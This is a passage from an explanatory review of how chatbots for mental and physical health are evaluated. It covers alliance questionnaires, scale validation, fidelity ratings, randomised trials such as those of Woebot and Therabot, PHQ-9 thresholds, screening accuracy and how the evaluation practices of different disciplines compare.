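These numbers are good evidence that many new users who answered felt warmly towards Woebot. The title's claim of "human-level bonds" needs more support. The study had no comparison group, and Darcy and colleagues did not run statistical tests on the differences from earlier studies. Those studies measured the bond after two to eight weeks of therapy, while Woebot's users had used it for less than a week. The group therapy figure came from a trial with people who had chronic tinnitus, a ringing in the ears. The comparison with human therapy used the bond score, which was Woebot's highest,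 while its scores for tasks were almost a point lower.

In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) found a similar bond score of 3.98 among 1,205 Wysa users with symptoms of anxiety or depression. They repeated the questionnaire three days later, but only 226 people answered again. They also searched the transcripts of 950 users for unprompted signs of bonding, so their study depended less on the questionnaire's wording.

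### How psychologists test a scale

Whether the new wording still measures an alliance is a question of validation. Psychologists usually begin with reliability, the consistency of the scores. One form is agreement between items, which they often measure with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items:

*α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)*

Alpha is 0 if the answers to different items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the items' variances. If people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. In the Woebot study, the variances of the 12 items add up to 17.8 and the variance of the total is about 94.5, so alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 17.8/94.5), or 0.89, which is good.

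Reliability can differ between groups of people. *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia* cites ten studies in which the SUS had an alpha between 0.83 and 0.97, but the alpha was 0.78 in its own sample of sexual assault survivors in South Africa. That is still acceptable, but researchers should check reliability again in each new group because of such differences. Psychologists also test whether people give similar answers a few days apart when nothing has changed.

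A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, so its validity needs separate evidence. Researchers check whether its scores agree with another measure of the same construct, and whether its items group together as the theory predicts. The alliance questionnaire has passed both tests in human therapy. According to *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, the questionnaire's scores correlate above 0.64 with those of another alliance questionnaire, and its items form three groups for bond, goals and tasks.

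Scores should also be distinct from measures of other constructs. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, people read replies by ChatGPT or a therapist and rated each reply on alliance, empathy, expectations, cultural competence and the therapist's skill, with one item for each. Alpha was 0.94, and a statistical model with a single underlying factor fitted the answers well. These results justified adding the items into one score, but they also suggest that readers mostly rated their overall impression of each reply. The "alliance" item, on whether the reply showed understanding of the speaker, has little in common with a 12-item alliance questionnaire for people in therapy.

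The same problem could affect chatbot users. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* found that people who felt emotionally safe, heard and understood gave higher scores for both alliance and acceptability. Alliance and acceptability may be different things with the same causes, or both questionnaires may largely measure how much people liked the chatbot.

To compare groups, researchers also need to test for measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the construct in the same way in each group. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* tested a five-item scale of attitudes to chatbots and found that the items worked similarly across gender, age and daily use of AI. Researchers would need to run the same kind of test on Woebot users and clients of human therapists to compare their alliance scores.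 Darcy and colleagues reported alpha, which does not test for invariance.

The last property is responsiveness, meaning that scores change when the construct does. Among the 53 Clare users who stayed for four weeks, alliance scores rose by only 0.20 points (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.42), while their use of the chatbot fell sharply. Their alliance may have been stable, or the questionnaire may have failed to detect a change. These explanations cannot be told apart without independent evidence of whether the relationship changed.

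### Can a chatbot respect its user?

Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, argue against simply replacing "therapist" with "program" because statements such as "The program and I respect each other" are awkward and may lead people to report a connection that isn't there. They asked parents who had used a digital parenting programme, which was not a chatbot, to describe the experience in their own words. Of the 64 who gave usable answers, 80% mentioned something about its tasks and none mentioned a bond. The questions were about the programme's advantages and effects, which probably encouraged parents to write about tasks. Still, this is almost the reverse of the Woebot result, where the bond scored highest and tasks lowest.

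*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* changed "people online" to "AI chat tools" in a questionnaire on social support, and warned that this was not a minor change of wording. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that alliance scores for the chatbot Clare may reflect users' expectations, satisfaction or tendency to see the program as human.

There are also reasonable arguments for applying the idea of alliance to chatbots. Taylor and colleagues note that Bordin described the alliance as a relationship with a "change agent" and thought that it could form outside therapy. The client's questionnaire has also always measured the client's perception. A client may believe that a bored therapist likes them, and that belief may be enough to bring them back. *A bridge, not a destination* describes the disagreement as being about whether users project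 human qualities onto the chatbot or have a mutual relationship with it. If alliance helps because of what the client believes, projection might be enough for a chatbot to help.

This defence works better for some items than for others. A person can judge whether an exercise addresses their problem, no matter who or what suggested it. Items about agreement on goals apply to chatbots nearly as well, provided that the chatbot lets users set goals. But Woebot followed a script and had no opinion of its users, so "I believe Woebot likes me" cannot mean the same thing as it would about a therapist. Researchers who report only the total score combine items that apply well to chatbots with items that may not.

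*Like a Therapist, But Not* gives some support for separating them. It classified posts by whether what the AI offered matched the writer's tasks and goals, and by how strong the writer's bond with the AI was, then compared these ratings with the writer's attitude to using AI. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one, the figure was 0.93 for tasks, 0.79 for goals and 0.12 for the bond. The bond was therefore a poor guide to whether these writers were happy with the AI. The figures for tasks and goals are probably inflated, because a post that describes AI as helpful with a task is already close to expressing a positive opinion of it.

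Some researchers have built new scales instead. For example, Ashur and colleagues' inventory adds items on whether a program makes users feel accountable. Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* and knew of no standard definition of an alliance between a chatbot and its user.

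### Did the chatbot deliver the therapy?

Psychologists who train therapists or run trials often have experts rate recorded sessions for fidelity, which is whether the therapist delivered the treatment as intended. Fidelity concerns the process of therapy and does not depend on whether the client enjoyed the session.

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, applied the method to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan worthwhile activities and notice how these affect their mood. The chatbot's instructions were to lead the user through a single session of seven phases, from an introduction to a closing, and to work out a personal activity plan with them.

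The team tested the chatbot on artificial users because nobody had checked it yet. GPT-4o also played these users, based on four case descriptions from therapist training. The team varied traits such as severity of depression, openness to suggestions and attitude to chatbots, and had each artificial user complete the PHQ-9 to check that its depression was as severe as intended. Ten clinical experts (two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees) then rated 48 complete sessions. They knew they were reading a chatbot's sessions but learned only afterwards that the users were artificial.

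The experts used the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale, which has 14 items scored from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. The chatbot averaged 4.03 overall and above 3 on 13 of the 14 items. It did best on assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It did worst on explaining positive reinforcement (2.92), the idea that rewarding an activity makes people more likely to repeat it. On separate items, the experts gave it 5.90 for the safety of its messages but only 4.12 for rapport.

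The experts' comments help explain the scores. The chatbot followed the steps well but often accepted whatever the user proposed. In one session, it agreed to an evening nap as an activity without checking whether it would suit the person. In another, the user kept asking "What if that doesn't help?", and the chatbot answered each time without returning to the therapy. A satisfaction score would not have revealed these faults. The team could use the comments to write specific corrections, such as a rule for steering the conversation back to the plan.

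There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Each session in the main analysis had only one rater. When another therapist re-rated 18 of the sessions, agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.80), where 1 would be perfect agreement. The threshold of 3 comes from work with human therapists, and nobody has validated it for chatbots.

The artificial users were also too easy. Experts rated their difficulty at 1.23 out of 6 and noted that real patients often can't think of any activity they enjoy. Some of the artificial users were described as having suicidal thoughts, but none stated them outright, so the chatbot never used its crisis instructions. The high safety score is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond in a crisis. The team also used an old model, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and published in September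 2026, when OpenAI was already releasing GPT-6 Astra. The method should still work for newer models, but the scores may not apply to them.

Ratings by experts and users can complement each other. Heydari and colleagues had 31 people rate their own coaching conversations about their health, then had three health coaches rate each conversation separately. Users know whether the advice felt relevant to them, but a coach is more likely to notice when a question should have been asked and wasn't.

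### Why these measures matter

A chatbot can't help people who don't use it. Taylor and colleagues cite a review of 93 publicly available apps for mental health and well-being, in which a typical app kept only 3.3% of its users for 30 days. If a chatbot with that retention rate lowered depression by five points on the PHQ-9 in everyone who stayed for a month and did nothing for anyone else, the average benefit would be less than 0.2 points. Making the chatbot easier to keep using could then do more good than improving its advice.

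Process measures can also explain a result. If a trial of a therapy chatbot finds no benefit, the therapy may not suit these patients, or the chatbot may have delivered it badly. Fidelity ratings help distinguish these two explanations, which a symptom score cannot do. Alliance measures might also help, but the evidence that alliance predicts health is less consistent for self-guided apps than for human therapists.

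### Novelty, politeness and dropout

A good experience is not a substitute for better health, and the scores can mislead even about the experience, partly because users may give them while the app is still new to them. Woebot's users rated their bond with it within five days, when many were probably still curious about the app. The Clare logs show that use can fall sharply over the next three weeks.

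Politeness may also have raised the scores. Woebot itself asked users whether they thought it liked and respected them, and some may have answered more kindly than they would have on a researcher's form. Darcy and colleagues could have estimated this effect by randomly assigning users to answer either in the chat or on a separate page.

Dropout can make survey results misleading. After eight weeks, 18 of the 21 remaining users of the chatbot Clare (86%) said they would recommend it, but 348 people had actively used it at the start. From the survey alone, the share of all 348 who would recommend Clare could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the people who left would, to 99%, if all of them would.

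The Clare users who stayed longest had started with lower alliance scores than the group as a whole. The average was 3.76 in the earlier study of the whole group, but users who remained after four weeks had started at 3.20, and those who remained after eight weeks had started at 2.91. Some may have stayed for the €15 that participants received for completing the survey. Researchers cannot correct for dropout by guessing whether satisfied or unhappy users left, so they need to survey at least a sample of the people who did.

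## What do medical researchers measure, and why?

The medical team in the hypothetical example needed eight weeks, a comparison group and the PHQ-9 to find that depression scores fell three points more with the chatbot. Medical researchers accept this delay because people's health changes for many reasons. Someone who downloads a chatbot during a bad month will often feel better a month later anyway, so improvement among users doesn't show that the chatbot helped.

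### How a randomised trial works

*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The chatbot, which used speech recognition, tried to phone each patient seven times over six months. It asked about symptoms and medicines, followed a decision tree and gave advice on subjects such as alcohol and blood pressure. If a patient reported poor health, a researcher phoned within 24 to 48 hours.

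The team chose one primary outcome in advance, the change in score after six months on a 0-to-100 questionnaire about quality of life with the condition. They measured knowledge, habits, hospital visits and strokes as secondary outcomes. Choosing one primary outcome guards against chance findings. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, a chatbot with no effect has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. Researchers also enter the primary outcome in a public registry so that readers can check whether they changed it after seeing the data.

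A computer then randomly assigned four patients to the phone calls for every one assigned to usual care. On average, random assignment balances the groups on age, severity and everything else, including things nobody measured. The comparison group shows what would have happened without the chatbot, and in this trial it changed the conclusion. Quality of life among patients who received the calls rose from 69.9 to 79.9, which was statistically significant, but it also rose in the usual-care group, from 70.3 to 74.9. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference between the groups was only 2.08 points (95% confidence interval −7.79 to 11.96). Patients had nonetheless rated 88% of the calls and surveys they completed as useful.

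The trial was too small to show whether the calls helped. The team had calculated that it needed 385 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference, but it recruited only 103 because another company bought the firm that supplied the software. The confidence interval includes both a seven-point benefit and a seven-point harm.

Researchers normally analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even people who ignored the chatbot. If they left those people out, they would be comparing the chatbot's most motivated users with a group that includes less motivated people. They also try to follow everyone up and record harms in both groups, although most chatbot trials are too small to detect rare harms. In the heart trial, 3% of patients in the chatbot group had a stroke or heart attack, and none in the usual-care group did. But the usual-care group had only 21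 patients, so even a 3% risk would produce less than one case on average, and researchers can conclude almost nothing from the difference.

Other trials for physical conditions have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a trial by Persell and colleagues with 333 adults whose blood pressure was too high. A conversational coaching app lowered systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by 2.0 mmHg more than a simple tracking app with home monitoring. The confidence interval ranged from a fall of 4.9 mmHg to a rise of 0.8 mmHg relative to the tracking app, so the true difference could be zero. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management*, a review of nine studies, includes one programme that improved blood pressure control compared with usual care at both six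 and twelve months.

### What a PHQ-9 score means

No blood test measures depression, so trials usually rely on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. People rate how often each of nine symptoms, such as poor sleep or loss of interest, has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms.

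A trial can find a statistically significant change that patients would never notice, so researchers also estimate the smallest change that matters. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) asked 400 UK primary care patients every two weeks whether they felt better, the same or worse. Patients with moderate symptoms became more likely to say "better" than "the same" once their PHQ-9 score had fallen by about 1.7 points.

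In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (2021), Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues set a stricter standard. Using data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials, they looked for the fall in score at which a patient had a 50% chance of saying they felt better. The average was 3.7 points, but the figure rose sharply with the starting score, from three points for someone who started at 10 to five at 15 and eight at 20. Psychological therapy services in England use six points for everyone, a threshold designed to exceed the questionnaire's measurement error.

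A fall of three points could therefore be meaningful for someone with moderate depression and barely noticeable for someone with severe depression. These thresholds apply to changes in individuals, not to differences between groups. An average advantage of three points could mean that everyone improved by three extra points, or that half improved by six extra points and the rest by none. Trials can distinguish these cases by reporting how many people in each group improved by a meaningful amount.

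### From points to an effect size

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers often convert results into a standardised mean difference, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Suppose the chatbot group finishes with an average PHQ-9 score of 9, the comparison group finishes with 12, and the pooled standard deviation is 5:

*standardised mean difference = (12 − 9) ÷ 5 = 0.6*

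If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, the average chatbot user has milder symptoms than about 73% of the comparison group. As a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

The result depends on how much people vary as well as on how much they benefit. If a trial enrolled only people with similar symptoms and the standard deviation was 3, the same three-point difference would give 1.0 instead of 0.6. The chatbot would appear much more effective even though patients had not benefited any more.

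### The Woebot and Therabot trials

Two trials are especially well known. In 2017, Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested Woebot, a chatbot that follows a decision tree. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, an LLM chatbot that their team at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy dialogues that experts wrote or selected.

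| | Woebot | Therabot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a US university community | 210 US adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder |
| Comparison | E-book about depression | Waiting list |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 4 weeks with daily prompts, then 4 without |
| Dropout | 17% | 3% (7 people) |
| PHQ-9 result | 2.5 points lower than the comparison group at the end | Fell 3.5 points further by week 4 and 3.7 by week 8 |

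In the Woebot trial, the average PHQ-9 score at the end was 11.1 with the chatbot and 13.7 with the e-book, a standardised mean difference of 0.44. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.6 points, so the benefit could have been trivial or large enough for many patients to notice. Woebot had no advantage over the e-book for anxiety.

The result is less certain because 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The team estimated the missing data statistically, which assumes that the available data can account for who dropped out. If e-book readers tended to stop responding because they felt better, the trial overstated Woebot's benefit.

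Fitzpatrick and colleagues also did not register the trial, saying that the students were not a clinical population. But nearly half the students had moderately severe or severe symptoms. In the Woebot group, scores improved most on the question about moving slowly or being restless, and hardly changed on the questions about feeling down and sleeping badly. A lower total score may therefore not mean that users felt much less sad.

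Therabot's trial was larger and kept nearly all its participants. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical appraisal of the trial, reports that PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points in the chatbot group over four weeks and by 2.63 on the waiting list. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22, so the waiting list improved more than half as much as the chatbot group. The chatbot group also improved more on anxiety and concerns about weight.

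The size of the effect depends on how it is calculated. Dividing the difference in PHQ-9 changes by their standard deviation gives 0.58 at four weeks and 0.62 at eight. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) cites published effects of up to 0.90 for this trial. That figure is probably for depression, because the published effects for anxiety and weight concerns are no higher than 0.84. The results probably differ because the trial's statistical model used a different standard deviation. Both suggest a worthwhile benefit, but the first would count as moderate and the second as large.

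Trained staff also checked Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times, for example after it gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and its results do not show that the same software would be equally safe without supervision. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) told the public that the trial "consisted of 106 people", but that figure includes only those who received the chatbot.

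### How well can a chatbot detect illness?

Some chatbots identify people who may be ill instead of treating them. To evaluate these, medical researchers use measures of diagnostic accuracy, which look much like the performance scores of computer science. They compare the chatbot's verdict on each person with a reference standard, such as an interview with a clinician:

*sensitivity = people with the illness whom the test flags ÷ all people with the illness*

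*specificity = people without the illness whom the test clears ÷ all people without the illness*

Raising one usually lowers the other. *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly* compared different PHQ-9 cut-offs with a diagnostic interview:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged people who had depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.00 | 0.76 | 23% |
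| 10 or more | 0.83 | 0.95 | 53% |
| 15 or more | 0.60 | 0.98 | 71% |

At the usual cut-off of 10, almost half of the people flagged did not have depression, even though the specificity was 0.95. This implies that only about 6% of the population was depressed. Among 1,000 people, the test would correctly flag about 50 of the 60 with depression and wrongly flag 47 of the 940 without it. If a chatbot with the same sensitivity and specificity were used in a psychiatric clinic, a much smaller share of the people it flagged would be false alarms, because depression is more common there.

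*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. When LLMs screened for depression or anxiety, their sensitivity ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 and their specificity from 0.80 to 0.96. In a study of diary entries, GPT-3.5 had the highest sensitivity without extra training and the highest specificity with it. The version without extra training had an average sensitivity and specificity of 0.84, so its specificity must have been only about 0.76. This version detected nearly everyone with depression but would also have flagged about a quarter of those without it.

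Results for other conditions varied more. Given women's accounts of childbirth but no examples to learn from, ChatGPT detected only 20% of the women with post-traumatic stress disorder. A classifier trained on numerical representations of the same accounts detected 85%. Many of these studies tested an AI system on existing text, such as medical records, rather than a chatbot in conversation with a patient.

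Most of the studies gave no confidence intervals, which matters because many were small. If a chatbot detects 18 of 20 people with depression, its sensitivity is 0.90, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97.

The choice of reference standard also affects the scores. According to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 has a sensitivity of 0.88 compared with semi-structured interviews, in which clinicians can ask follow-up questions, but 0.67 to 0.75 compared with fully structured ones. Several studies in Morales Gil and colleagues' review used the PHQ-9 or a similar questionnaire as the reference. In those studies, a chatbot that matched the questionnaire perfectly would be scored as 100% accurate, even where the questionnaire was wrong.

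### Why medicine demands this evidence

Medical researchers measure whether a chatbot helps patients and record the patients it harms. A chatbot that feels helpful but does nothing for depression can harm people who use it in place of effective treatment. Clinicians who recommend it share responsibility for that choice, so they need both kinds of evidence.

Regulators also have to weigh a product's benefits against its risks when they decide whether a company may market it for a particular medical use. A high satisfaction score cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a trial of two versions of Woebot for mood and anxiety, states that the US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared or approved either version and that neither was available for general use.

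People who write clinical guidelines also have to compare chatbots with drugs, therapy and doing nothing, which is easier if trials measure the same outcomes. English therapy services already record the PHQ-9 as a standard measure, so they can interpret the results of a chatbot trial that uses it. The standards are not always well founded. Kounali and colleagues note that NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, once proposed a minimum important change on another depression scale based solely on an expert group's opinion.

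### Waiting lists and other weak comparisons

Many trials compare chatbot users with people on a waiting list. This can exaggerate the chatbot's benefit, because its users get daily attention and expect to improve, while people on the waiting list may put off other attempts to get better. The Therabot trial used a waiting list, so it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's therapy techniques from the effect of having something to talk to. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so their expectations could have influenced the scores.

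Trialists can reply that many patients do wait for treatment. The Mental Elf quotes the head of an English mental health trust saying that waits for psychological therapy exceed a year. Heinz and colleagues also planned to contact both groups equally often where they could. These are good reasons to compare a chatbot with waiting, but a positive result doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a book or a walk.

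A trial can also fail to show a benefit when it compares a chatbot with a waiting list. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested Wysa among London patients waiting for therapy. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Researchers screened 2,161 patients but randomised only 76 and then lost 30 of them, so the trial was too small to rule out a benefit. A recent meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found larger effects when chatbots were compared with books than with waiting lists, although there were few studies of either kind.

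Researchers have begun to use stronger comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessment alone. If the therapy chatbot did better than ChatGPT, the difference would be less likely to come from the attention that any chatbot provides. The trial of two Woebot versions used a closer comparison, between a generative version and a rule-based one, so the team could isolate the effect of generated text and keep the 160 participants from knowing which version they had.

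Another trial compared Woebot with group cognitive behavioural therapy led by a clinician. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that Woebot was "noninferior" over four weeks. In a noninferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment may be and then test whether it stays within that margin. The result means little if the margin is too wide, because a much less effective treatment could also qualify.

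### Short follow-up

Depression can return after months, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues followed users for about two weeks and Heinz and colleagues for eight. Trialists often reply that early studies only need to show whether a larger trial is worthwhile, which is reasonable if the larger trial follows. Fitzpatrick and colleagues called for more participants, a longer course and a later check on whether the gains lasted.

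Longer follow-up can produce less encouraging results. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, and Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, report that access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression around childbirth. Yesil describes results over a year.

### What software did the patients use?

Medical papers usually describe the patients much better than the software. *A Systematic Review on Healthcare Artificial Intelligent Conversational Agents for Chronic Conditions* (Bin Sawad, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 26 studies and found that most gave too little technical detail for other researchers to repeat them. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues cite a more recent review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed models without giving enough information to identify the version. The name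 "ChatGPT" describes a treatment poorly because the company can change the model behind it from one month to the next.

Trialists do not always have these details. Trivedi and colleagues could not find out how the speech recognition and language processing in their own trial worked, because the software was proprietary and the supplier had changed hands. Without them, nobody else can test the same program or work out which part of it failed. Researchers could make disclosure a condition of working with a supplier, although small teams may have little bargaining power.

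### Slow trials and fast-changing models

Chatbots often change or disappear before the results of their trials are published. The trial of the two Woebot versions recruited participants in October 2023 and was published in May 2025, shortly before the company withdrew the app. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, published in April 2026, reports an eight-week trial that also tested Woebot, which readers could no longer use. Trials of physical health chatbots have the same problem. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began in February 2024, 28 months before publication. Morales Gil and colleagues also conclude that the technology has advanced faster than the studies needed to validate it.

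A trial tests a way of treating people as well as a piece of software. If daily exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy help students with depression, a later program that gives the same exercises in the same way will probably help too. This argument works well for rule-based chatbots. Woebot's decision tree stayed the same throughout the 2017 trial, and another developer could copy it almost line by line. The argument is weaker for LLMs, because a new model may respond differently to every message even if its instructions stay the same.

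A newer model could be better at medical questions and also more inclined to agree with a depressed user who says that nothing will help. A trial of an older version therefore may not give a minimum estimate of the newer one's benefit, even if the newer one is generally more capable. Researchers need at least to check whether the new version still delivers the treatment that worked in the trial.

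Researchers can keep the model fixed during a trial and report exactly which version they used. This makes the result easier to interpret, but participants may then spend months using a chatbot with known faults. If the team fixes a dangerous fault halfway through, as it probably should, later participants receive a slightly different treatment. Drug trials rarely face this problem, because the drug doesn't change during the trial.

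## How far apart are the disciplines in practice, and is discipline the cause?

Real studies overlap more than those of the three hypothetical teams, which each measured only one of the three things. Several groups of researchers have counted what published studies measured, and the gap they found between disciplines depends heavily on which studies they included.

### Computer science papers and PubMed papers

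*An Integrative Survey on Mental Health Conversational Agents* (Cho, Rai and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison. It covers 102 papers on mental health chatbots from 2017 to 2022, each presenting a chatbot model or an experiment, and uses the database that held a paper as a stand-in for its discipline. Four databases represent computer science: the ACL Anthology (language processing), AAAI (artificial intelligence), IEEE (engineering) and ACM (computing in general, including human-computer interaction). PubMed, a database of biomedical research, represents medicine.

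| | Computer science | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 59 | 43 |
| Used automatic evaluation of any kind | 30 (51%) | 13 (30%) |
| Used a generative chatbot | 10 (17%) | 0 |
| Focused on no particular condition | 32 (54%) | 21 (49%) |
| Had authors from both fields | 9 (15%) | 11 (26%) |

"Automatic evaluation" here covers both scores for the model's text, such as BLEU and perplexity, and usage logs, such as the number of sessions. None of the 13 PubMed papers measured the model's performance, so they relied on data about users. The paper does not report how many of the 30 computer science papers measured performance and how many only counted sessions. The share of computer science papers that measured model performance could therefore be as high as 51%, compared with zero in PubMed, or it could be much lower.

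The contrast is sharpest between PubMed and the ACL Anthology. Of the 43 PubMed papers, 40 measured human outcomes, many with questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. All six ACL Anthology papers assessed only the quality of the dialogue, such as its fluency or friendliness. But those six are only a tenth of the computer science sample, and Cho, Rai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their numbers may be too small to represent a field. Across computer science, 29 of the 59 papers used no automatic evaluation.

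Computer scientists asked people for their opinions more often than this contrast suggests. Some form of human evaluation appeared in 89 papers. If 40 of those were the PubMed papers, the other 49 were in computer science, or 83% of the computer science papers. Human evaluation here includes user feedback and the judgments of people who read transcripts, so much of it was probably about rating the chatbot rather than measuring anyone's health. For the same reason, the 40 PubMed papers may not all have measured a change in symptoms. The two groups seem to differ more in what they asked people than in whether they asked them.

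Some of the differences that Cho, Rai and colleagues describe look small in their own figures. Their abstract describes computer science papers as focused on LLM techniques, but only 10 of the 59 used a generative model. They also write that medical papers often address a specific condition while computer science papers mostly do not, but 51% of the medical papers and 46% of the computer science papers did.

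### Studies that measure several things at once

Reviews of studies with users show much more overlap. Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, listed every instrument used in 32 experimental studies, from depression questionnaires to session logs. Of the 203 instruments, 60.6% measured clinical outcomes, 36.9% measured user experience and only 1% measured technical performance. The remaining 1.5% checked things such as whether participants had paid attention to the instructions.

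These percentages count instruments, and each study used between two and 16 self-report instruments, so one study could count eight times as much as another. Of the 32 studies, however, 30 measured both clinical outcomes and user experience, and the other two measured only clinical outcomes, so there was almost no division in this group between teams that measured satisfaction and teams that measured symptoms.

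The same overlap appears outside mental health. Bin Sawad and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of chronic conditions, of which 25 measured user experience, 18 took health-related measures and six measured technical performance. Only one study did not measure user experience, so at least 17 of the 18 that took health-related measures also measured user experience.

Chatbot studies in one medical specialty, cancer genetics, used measures of user experience more than any other kind. Scalia, Laprise and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of chatbots that assess a person's inherited risk of cancer or explain genetic testing, in *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment*. The studies used 136 measures, with a median of 8.5 per study. Measures of emotional response and technical performance were the least common. Only half the studies measured what patients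 had learned, although patients need to understand a genetic test before they can give informed consent to it.

The purpose of these chatbots probably explains this better than the researchers' discipline. A chatbot that prepares people for a genetic test does not treat anything, and a study would need many years and a very large number of patients to find out whether it prevented cancer. Researchers can find out in an afternoon whether people finished the conversation and found it useful. A medical team that tested a chatbot for depression could measure a clinical outcome within weeks.

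Gong and colleagues found a similar preference for asking users. Of their 132 studies of mental health chatbots, 126 used questionnaires or standardised scales and 43 used interviews. Among those 126 studies, 87 (69%) had fewer than 100 participants and four (3.2%) had more than 1,000. The paper gives these percentages as 64.96% and 2.92%, which would fit a total of 137 studies and may be left over from an earlier version of the dataset. The average of 533 participants is misleading because more than half of it comes from a single study with 36,070, the same number as in the Woebot study of users' bonds.

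Sample size can influence what a team measures, whatever its discipline. With 80 people, researchers can estimate average satisfaction on a five-point scale to within about 0.2 points. They would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect on depression (a standardised mean difference of 0.3). A small grant may not cover that many.

### Where the three-discipline claim comes from

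In the introduction to their review, Gong and colleagues claim that the priorities of computer science, psychology and medicine lead to one-sided evaluations, and they cite Wilson and Marasoiu in support.

Wilson and Marasoiu write that research on chatbots has to meet the standards of both human-computer interaction and public health, and that these standards are "at times contradictory". Their example is the randomised trial, which can show whether a chatbot works but gives designers limited help in improving it. They support the claim that the standards sometimes conflict by citing a 2018 paper by Blandford and colleagues on interdisciplinary research into digital health.

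The claim changed between the two reviews. Wilson and Marasoiu describe how hard it is for a team to meet the standards of two fields in one study, whereas Gong and colleagues describe teams that meet one discipline's standards and neglect the rest. Gong and colleagues also replace the two fields with three broader disciplines. Their extension is plausible, and they are in a good position to make it after reading 132 studies, but the work they cite does not establish it.

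Neither review tested the claim that disciplines evaluate chatbots differently. Wilson and Marasoiu included only studies with evidence of a health impact. They left out technical papers about chatbots that nobody had yet tried and papers about users' perceptions, which are where computer scientists and HCI researchers would be most likely to ignore clinical outcomes. Gong and colleagues sorted their results by type of measure, method and timing, but not by discipline. Their review shows that evaluations vary a great deal, but not whether a psychologist's evaluation tends to differ from a doctor's.

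### Search rules that produce the result

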